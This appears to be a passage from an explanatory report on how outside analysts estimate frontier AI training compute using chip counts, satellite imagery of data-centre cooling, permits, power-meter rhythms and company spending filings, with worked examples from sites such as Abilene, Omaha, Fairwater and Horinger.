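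Developers also use many of their chips for other purposes, such as serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone to renting H100s at $2 an hour, the chips could have performed about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at 20% of peak. That is about 70 times 10^26 FLOP, the level Anthropic says most of its models that year stayed below. The spending is consistent with that statement, but it would be equally consistent with a figure ten times higher.

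Chip counts could again set a tighter ceiling on training compute for the very largest models. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the biggest training runs grow about fivefold a year, faster than the world's stock of chips. If that continued, they would eventually need most of a developer's chips. For other models, chip counts alone give too loose a limit, and an analyst also needs evidence of which chips the developer used to train the model and for how long.

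## What do satellite images, permits and power records show?

Chip sales show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them, but not where the chips are or when they began running. Analysts can often learn this by studying data centres. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, and a large AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI measures this equipment to estimate a site's IT power, the electrical power it supplies to its computers. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

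### Finding and recognising a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch usually starts with a public lead from a company announcement, news article, social media or a commercial database. Some leads give only a town or county. Analysts then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, have ten-metre pixels, which are small enough to show cleared land and new roofs but not individual machines. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch needs images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

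An AI data centre differs from a warehouse of the same size mainly in the equipment on and around it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a regular row along the walls and have no fans. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building. Epoch looks for all of these features together, since a substation alone might supply a neighbouring factory.

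The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author helped build Epoch's database, says that images alone are probably not enough to find data centres. The buildings are so plain and vary so much that an analyst who didn't know where to look could miss even a very large one.

### Dating the construction

A large site opens one building at a time over months or years, so its computing capacity depends on the date. Images taken a few weeks apart show when builders clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling units. They don't show when the chips start running, so analysts have to infer that date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, about a Google site in Nebraska, dates the first building's opening to April 2024 because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the outdoor equipment for five.

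Parked cars can also help show which buildings are operating. The Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes an image from September 2025 in which many cars are neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surround Building 2. Epoch concluded that Building 1 was fully operational and Building 2 was not.

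A building can look finished well before its chips are running. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI listed 1 April as their start date. On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. In the roughly seven weeks between the two dates, the chips in two such buildings could perform about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% of their 8-bit peak, more than four times California's threshold.

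Company announcements can misstate how far construction has progressed. Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined images from earlier that month, which show that workers had not finished the foundations. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the first phase to December 2026.

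### From fans to megawatts

To estimate how much heat a site can remove, Epoch first identifies the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, 24 on each unit at Abilene. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large fans. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It then calculates:

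IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power (the whole site's power capacity, including cooling) to IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. If a Google site had 110 MW of cooling capacity and a cooling overhead of 1.1, its IT power would be 100 MW (110 ÷ 1.1) and its facility power 120 MW (100 × 1.2).

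Epoch was able to check its model of cooling towers at Omaha. An image of one building there shows seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, equal to 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure converts to:

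144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the size of the cooling towers. Even with a cooling overhead of 1.2, towers of that capacity could serve about 175 MW of IT power, while Epoch lists 79 MW for each Omaha building. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their nominal rating. An analyst who assumed that the computers needed all the cooling would have overestimated their power by a factor of about 2.

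### What permits and filings add

Developers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for a data centre because its backup generators pollute the air. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Suppose a developer applies to install 70 generators of 3 MW each. If they are meant to carry the whole site at full load, facility power is about 210 MW, which means 150 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. If the generators covered only half the load, IT power would be 300 MW.

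Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, which images can't show before work begins. But plans change, and some local governments don't put the documents online.

Gas turbines need air permits too, and more developers are installing them to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The turbines' capacity can be much smaller than a site's total demand. At Abilene, the permits list turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, while the eight buildings need nearly 1,200 MW by Epoch's estimate. A developer may also install more turbines than its permits allow. At Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, while the company had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI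 began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

A permit is good evidence that a developer wants to build something, but poor evidence that it has done so. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 59 American data centres with plans for a total of about 90 GW of on-site generation. By mid-2026, about 36% of that capacity had permits, but only about 2 GW was operating.

Grid operators publish requests for new connections, which can reveal a large site early. The total power requested far exceeds what developers have built. According to Thomas, large customers in Texas had requested about 226 GW, while all 99 sites in Epoch's worldwide database had a total facility power of about 20 GW in late 2026. Requests for real sites can also be hard to match to particular buildings. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the American Midwest, planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in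 Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 737 MW of IT power for the first two buildings there, or about 880 MW including cooling and other overheads, and notes that the figures don't fully agree.

Building registrations and tax agreements record a developer's schedules and commitments. A Texas filing gave a completion date of 24 December 2025 for work on Abilene's second building, and Epoch used this date because the images were consistent with it. The date in another filing, for the fourth building, had already passed by March 2026, but the building was still not fully operational. A tax abatement agreement, in which a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment, may give a sum of money instead of a power capacity. An investment of $10 billion would pay for about 260 MW of IT power at Epoch's current estimate of $38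 billion per gigawatt, or about 230 MW at its November 2025 estimate of $44 billion. The developer may also spend less than it promised. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but later moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took on a 900 MW project next door.

Satellite images can also show that a claim is exaggerated. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware, January 2026) reported that Epoch AI had found only 350 MW of cooling capacity at xAI's second Memphis site, which Musk had said was running at 1 GW. By June the site had grown, and several kinds of evidence gave similar figures for its size. According to Epoch AI, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, while the company's securities filing implied at least 830 MW.

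### Six estimates for one building

Estimates from these sources can differ considerably, even for a site that analysts know well. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's models of cooling equipment and chips. Epoch settled on 147 MW, the figure it considered most trustworthy and consistent with the rest. The highest estimate is 29% above that.

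A later disclosure by Oracle supports Epoch's choice. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings were ready, with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI takes this as IT power because it matches the IT power per building that Crusoe, which developed the site, had reported earlier. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 103 MW of IT power means 144 MW of facility power, within 2% of Epoch's figure. Oracle's disclosure is not fully independent confirmation, since Epoch had used Crusoe's report among its sources and Oracle may have repeated Crusoe's number.

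Companies often announce a data center's power in megawatts without saying whether the figure includes cooling. Someone who took 147 MW as the IT power of an Abilene building would overestimate its chip count by more than 40%.

### From megawatts to chips

Each chip needs more power than its own rating, because the server around it contains other processors, memory and networking equipment. The data centre also has computers outside the AI servers. Epoch multiplies the chip's rated power by an overhead for each:

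chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The IT overhead is 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, which Oracle installed at Abilene, the two overheads together come to 1.74. Nvidia rates each chip in these servers at about 1,200 watts, so one chip needs about 2.09 kW of IT power. For one Abilene building, this gives:

103,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 49,000 chips

Each chip has an 8-bit peak of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the building's peak is about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's own figures are 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents. At 20% of peak, the building could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days.

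This calculation can easily be off by a factor of 2. Nvidia's data sheets usually give speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips some of the numbers and rarely applies in training. Those speeds are double the ones an analyst should use. The name GB200 is also ambiguous. It officially refers to a unit with two of the chips counted here, but many people in the industry use it for one. The power estimate can show which meaning applies. If the 50,000 GB200s in each Abilene building were pairs, the building would hold 100,000 chips and need about 209 MW of IT power, twice what Oracle disclosed.

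For most sites, outsiders don't know which chips are inside, so Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying at the time and normally assumes that they went into service three months after delivery. The opening date therefore affects the estimated number and type of chips, even when the power is certain. At Omaha, Epoch assigns about 40,000 H100-equivalents to the building that opened in 2024 and about 111,000 to the one that it estimates opened in June 2026, although both have 79 MW of IT power. The estimate for the newer building is almost three times higher because Epoch assumes that it holds newer, more efficient chips. If Google filled it with older chips instead, the estimate could be nearly three times too high.

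### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives any estimate of IT power an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are log-normal, this is equivalent to about a factor of 1.5 at 90% confidence. Estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of 2, because manufacturers' specifications allow the same unit to run under very different conditions, but Epoch has not seen an error that large in practice. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of these figures, though, so errors at new sites may be larger.

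These ranges assume that the analyst has correctly identified the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Epoch first mistook the large fans for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes a closed water system with 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 metres) across. They are slightly larger than the fans at Omaha, but a fan that blows air over sealed pipes removes much less heat than one that helps water evaporate. Epoch now estimates the building's IT power at 369 MW, or about 440 MW including overheads, so its first estimate was 3 to 4 times too high.

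Epoch spotted this mistake because the result was absurd. It could have missed a smaller one of the same kind, because a figure twice the true value might have seemed plausible for a new AI data centre.

Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would have four buildings and 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, but called this projection more speculative than Epoch's other estimates. Microsoft later redesigned the site, and Epoch AI now expects eleven buildings with a total of 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW including overheads, by mid-2028.

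Some data centres don't have visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet a building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover this design, so an estimate has to come from company statements or other documents. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

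An analyst may also misjudge what a building is for. Epoch had included five ordinary data centres and a tent-like structure in its estimate for Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio. An industry expert told Epoch that the tent was not for AI and that the chips Epoch was counting were in other buildings. Removing all six structures lowered Epoch's estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

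### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the sites' capacity with its estimate of all chips sold. Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put it at about 15% in November 2025, based on 13 American sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September 2026, based on 86 sites.

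The missing half may be at sites Epoch hasn't covered rather than at hidden ones. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded much beyond the United States. Many sites below 100 MW could together hold a large share of the missing capacity. Until the database includes them, a company's listed sites can't be used to set an upper limit on its computing capacity.

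*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because companies can house smaller ones in ordinary buildings. The higher limit seems more realistic for analysts working with commercial images and no leads. Even a 10 MW site would matter to a European regulator, because 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 20% of peak could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. They would need almost ten months to reach California's threshold.

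### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Permits and company reports helped Epoch at Omaha and Abilene. It has fewer such documents in China, so its study of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, tests how much satellite images can reveal without them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Buildings in the north zone have few or no visible cooling towers, while rows of towers cover the roofs in the west and south zones. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and so need more cooling, which is why Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone. The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings.

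Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses signs of active cooling to judge whether the four buildings were operating. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" surround the fans, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the buildings had shown signs of cooling by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI relies on a local government notice from September that the building had completed an acceptance procedure, and allows another three months for Huawei to install the servers.

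To estimate how much of the buildings' 286 MW capacity is in use, Epoch multiplies it by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger district. The result is about 216 MW, of which the three operating buildings account for 170 MW. The district average may be wrong for these buildings, which are newer and hold Huawei's own equipment.

Cottier and Bye inferred the site's chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. They estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They consider the number of chips plausible because it is only about 11% of the 910Cs sold. The low share shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the site, but not that it sent them there.

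Horinger has far less computing capacity for its power than the American buildings that opened in 2025 and 2026, mainly because Huawei's chips are less efficient. It is about level with Omaha's first building, for which Epoch assumes older Google chips:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, three buildings | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Omaha, first building (2024) | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
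| Fairwater, first building (2026) | 369 MW | 446,000 | 1,210 |
| Abilene, first building (2025) | 103 MW | 127,000 | 1,230 |
| Omaha, third building (2026) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |

Applying Abilene's ratio to Horinger would give about 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch's range. Smuggled Nvidia chips could instead lead to an underestimate, since a building that held them would look the same from above as one full of Huawei chips.

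### Whether the chips are in use

Counting cooling units gives a site's capacity, but Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance. Moving fans and water vapour show that a building is producing heat, but not whether it is running at 30% or 90% of capacity.

Thermal images give somewhat more information. SynMax, which sells data on energy infrastructure, flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater on 20 August 2026. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) describes warm and cool sections in one hall's cooling equipment, which suggests that the hall was running at partial load. A commercial database still listed the hall as under construction, so the flight showed that the listing was out of date. The neighbouring hall gave no strong signal because its cooling units are on the sides of the building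 and the camera pointed down. The midday sun had also warmed the roofs and concrete, which made warm equipment harder to distinguish.

SynMax did not convert the temperatures into megawatts. It lists a capacity of 114 MW for the first Fairwater facility, while Epoch estimates 369 MW of IT power for what seems to be the same building. The two figures may cover different equipment, but if they cover the same equipment, at least one is wrong by far more than a factor of 1.4.

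Satellites can now take thermal images as well. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, enough to tell buildings apart. Repeated images could show when a site starts up or shuts down, though each captures only a moment and clouds can block the view. The images don't show what the computers are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mining site, and the heat from an AI data centre would look much the same.

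### Training or serving users

Electricity readings can show how much power a site used over time, so they indicate its activity better than a count of cooling fans. An ordinary utility meter records the total every 15 minutes or every hour. An analyst could use these readings to calculate average consumption and see when a new building began operating. But the analyst couldn't tell from the total whether the data centre was training models or serving customers, because both can use a lot of power.

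Training and serving users are easier to tell apart in second-by-second power records. During pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. Power rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that takes about a second. When a model serves users, the chips handle many unrelated requests, so their power use fluctuates without a regular rhythm. Large training runs can cause swings big enough to create problems for the grid. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

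*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter for a whole facility can detect this rhythm. The length of the cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency can fail. The paper's program instead examines how the strength of each frequency changes over time and finds the most likely continuous path of the drifting frequency. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings in which the site was mainly serving users. The meter had to take at least two readings per second, whereas an ordinary utility meter takes at most one every 15 minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that only served users. An investigator would therefore need to combine evidence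 from many periods.

These results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took their description of training from earlier work on grid stability. For serving, they built their own description and chose how strongly power use would fluctuate. They assigned 90% of the AI computing power to one main job and the rest to smaller training jobs. At a site where several large jobs shared the computing power more evenly, each rhythm would be weaker. Other machinery with a regular cycle could set off the detector, and an operator could try to disguise the rhythm, though this would usually have drawbacks.

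Even a reliable detector would show only that training was taking place, not which model was being trained. It might also miss much of reinforcement learning, since it looks for the synchronised steps typical of pretraining. While Reflection was training Beam with reinforcement learning, about 80% of the chips were generating attempts at tasks, so from outside their power use might have looked more like serving users than training.

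## How much of a developer's capacity went into one model?

Chip records and satellite images can show how fast a group of machines can calculate, in FLOP/s. To get from that speed to a model's training compute, an analyst also needs to know what share of the machines trained the model, for how long, and at what utilisation:

training compute ≈ capacity × share × length × utilisation

An H100 has an 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 35% utilisation perform:

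100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × (90 × 86,400) × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

If the developer trains in 16-bit numbers, the peak is half as high and the total is 2.7 × 10^26. The 35% utilization is also high for 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek achieved 17% with V3, which would give a total of 2.6 × 10^26.

The example assumes that every chip worked on the same model for the full 90 days. Keeping the 100,000 H100-equivalents, the 35% and the 8-bit peak, but changing the share and the length, gives these totals in FLOP:

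| Share of the machines | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 40 times the lowest. The share accounts for a factor of 10 and the length for a factor of 4.

Suppose these are 90% ranges and the errors are log-normal. The share is then uncertain by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and the length by a factor of 2. For pretraining utilisation, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35%, which works out at about a factor of 1.7. Capacity estimated from a site's power adds a factor of about 1.5. Together:

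exp(√((ln 3.2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.7)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 4.5

Learning the exact capacity would reduce this only to 4.3, learning the exact length to 3.8, and learning the share to 2.6. Better satellite images therefore help very little unless the analyst also finds out what the machines were doing.

### How long training runs last

Some developers publish how long a training run took. Reflection, for example, pretrained Beam in 22 days and then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning. For closed models, analysts have to rely on trends and dates.

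Epoch AI looked at 38 language models that were each among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Their training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If a developer trained a model for 90 days in 2024 and followed this trend, it would train one for about 176 days in 2026.

Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts early has to use older chips and older methods. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date, methods improve threefold a year, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. The best length for the run, in years, is then:

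1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71

The best length for a training run comes to 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's median estimate, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch expects the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues centrally estimate, the best length is under six months. The limit is economic, so a developer could exceed it, but it would usually do better to start later.

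Dates can narrow the range for a particular model. A run can't start before its machines are working, and it has to end before the developer releases the model. If a data centre opened on 1 March and the model came out on 1 September, training there took at most six months. It probably took less, because developers also test a model before release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's main training run for GPT-4.5 lasted 90 to 165 days, from about May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so an analyst who assumed training continued until the release would have added about five months to the run.

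The time between two releases is a worse guide. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, so all three may come from one pretraining run.

The number of machines can also change during a run. Epoch believes developers can, with some engineering work, add chips to a run in progress. If a cluster grows steadily from 50,000 to 100,000 chips over a 90-day run, the run gets only three-quarters of the chip time it would have had with 100,000 chips throughout.

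### Experiments, final runs and serving users

A final training run is the one that produces the released model. Before that run, a developer tests ideas in smaller runs, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. It also needs chips to serve its users.

The most detailed public breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, put its spending at $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users). They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and all research and development (R&D) compute to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about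 $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending. The total is somewhat uncertain because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies release most of their models, so each model's training compute is easier to estimate.

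| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%.

The share in the formula above applies only while the run lasts, whereas a yearly spending share in effect combines that share with the run's length. If a developer's fleet stays the same size and final runs take 7% of its chip time over a year, they use the equivalent of the whole fleet for about 26 days, such as half the fleet for 51 days or a quarter of it for 102 days. An analyst who trusts the yearly share therefore doesn't need to know the length of the run, but the total covers every model released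 that year.

Spending shares also understate the final runs' share of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, a 10% share of R&D spending would be 18% of the operations. Reinforcement learning further complicates the conversion from spending to operations. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, without explaining the difference. At 5% utilisation, a month of reinforcement learning performs about as many operations as four days of pretraining at 35% on the same chips.

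Three companies are too few to establish a typical share, and the share can change quickly within one company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the compute used in its flagship model's final training run fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. An analyst who scaled up GPT-4.5's training compute in line with OpenAI's spending would have wrongly estimated that GPT-5 used more.

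Meta had a similar gap between its capacity and its largest disclosed run. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there. Yet the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about a third of the cluster and less than 5% of the 700,000-plus H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of 2024. Meta also needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

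Anthropic has published figures on its compute allocation, but they don't give the share used for a final training run. In September 2026 it reported that safety research had taken about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. It also gave a figure of 12%, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes as the safety share within AI-led R&D, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work. On either reading, the remaining R&D compute could have gone to one large run, several small ones or none. A single week would also be too short to represent a run that lasts for months.

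Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of the number of chips, but any breakdown of their use depends on how the developer labels its own jobs. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that outsiders would need the category definitions and a way to rerun the classification on a random sample of the work to check the allocation. They can't get either from chip sales or satellite images.

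### Rented, shared and scattered machines

Even the total from which a developer takes its share is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get theirs from a parent company that also needs chips for other things. Epoch estimates how much capacity each leading developer could use at the end of 2025. The last column gives the share of that capacity that would perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in 90 days at 20% of the 8-bit peak:

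| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.3% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 5.1% |

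OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 chips. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. DeepMind's figure includes a guess that it used between a third and two-thirds of Google's chips.

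Several companies can also share one site, and satellite images don't show which of them is using the chips. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites near Memphis in mid-2026. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Google's contract to rent another 110,000 chips, probably also about 280,000 H100-equivalents, was due to start in October. If the sites had not grown by then, SpaceXAI would have had at most about 840,000 H100-equivalents left. An analyst who attributed all the chips at both sites to SpaceXAI would have overestimated its capacity by at least two-thirds.

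A developer can also train one model at several sites at once. Anthropic is probably the only user of Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Epoch counts about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably also uses a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000. If it trained one model at both, the upper limit on that run's compute would be 43% higher than an estimate from the Indiana site alone. Epoch thinks developers may spread training over more clusters once longer runs stop being worthwhile.

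Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because chips can generate many attempts without exchanging results after every step. But there seems to be little public evidence of how often developers split a run between sites, so an upper limit has to include every site the developer could use.

### What spending records add

When a company sells shares to the public, it has to disclose its finances, and this can help where the chips belong to someone else. Spending converts to training compute as follows:

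training compute ≈ spending on the run ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

At 20% of the 8-bit peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million.

Anthropic's spending is now far above that. Its filings show $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You). Outsiders could easily miss a $140 million run in a company-wide total of that size.

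*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November 2026 filing also lists $895.4 billion of compute commitments. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that sum would take more than 22 years to spend. The commitments are for future capacity, so they don't help estimate the training compute of a model that already exists.

Assuming the wrong price per chip-hour can cause a large error. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract for 110,000 chips. If those chips amount to 280,000 H100-equivalents, Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour. An analyst who assumed the usual $2 would have inferred 630,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many. Anthropic may have paid high prices too, since it bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.

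These figures give a rough estimate for Anthropic. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on training models and, Epoch AI infers, $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60% of the total. Suppose R&D took the same share of the $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D spending, the lowest and highest of the three shares above. At $2 to $4.50 an hour and 20% of the 8-bit peak, final runs would have totalled between 1.8 × 10^26 and 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The 60% is probably too high for 2026, because Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that it must need many more chips to serve its users.

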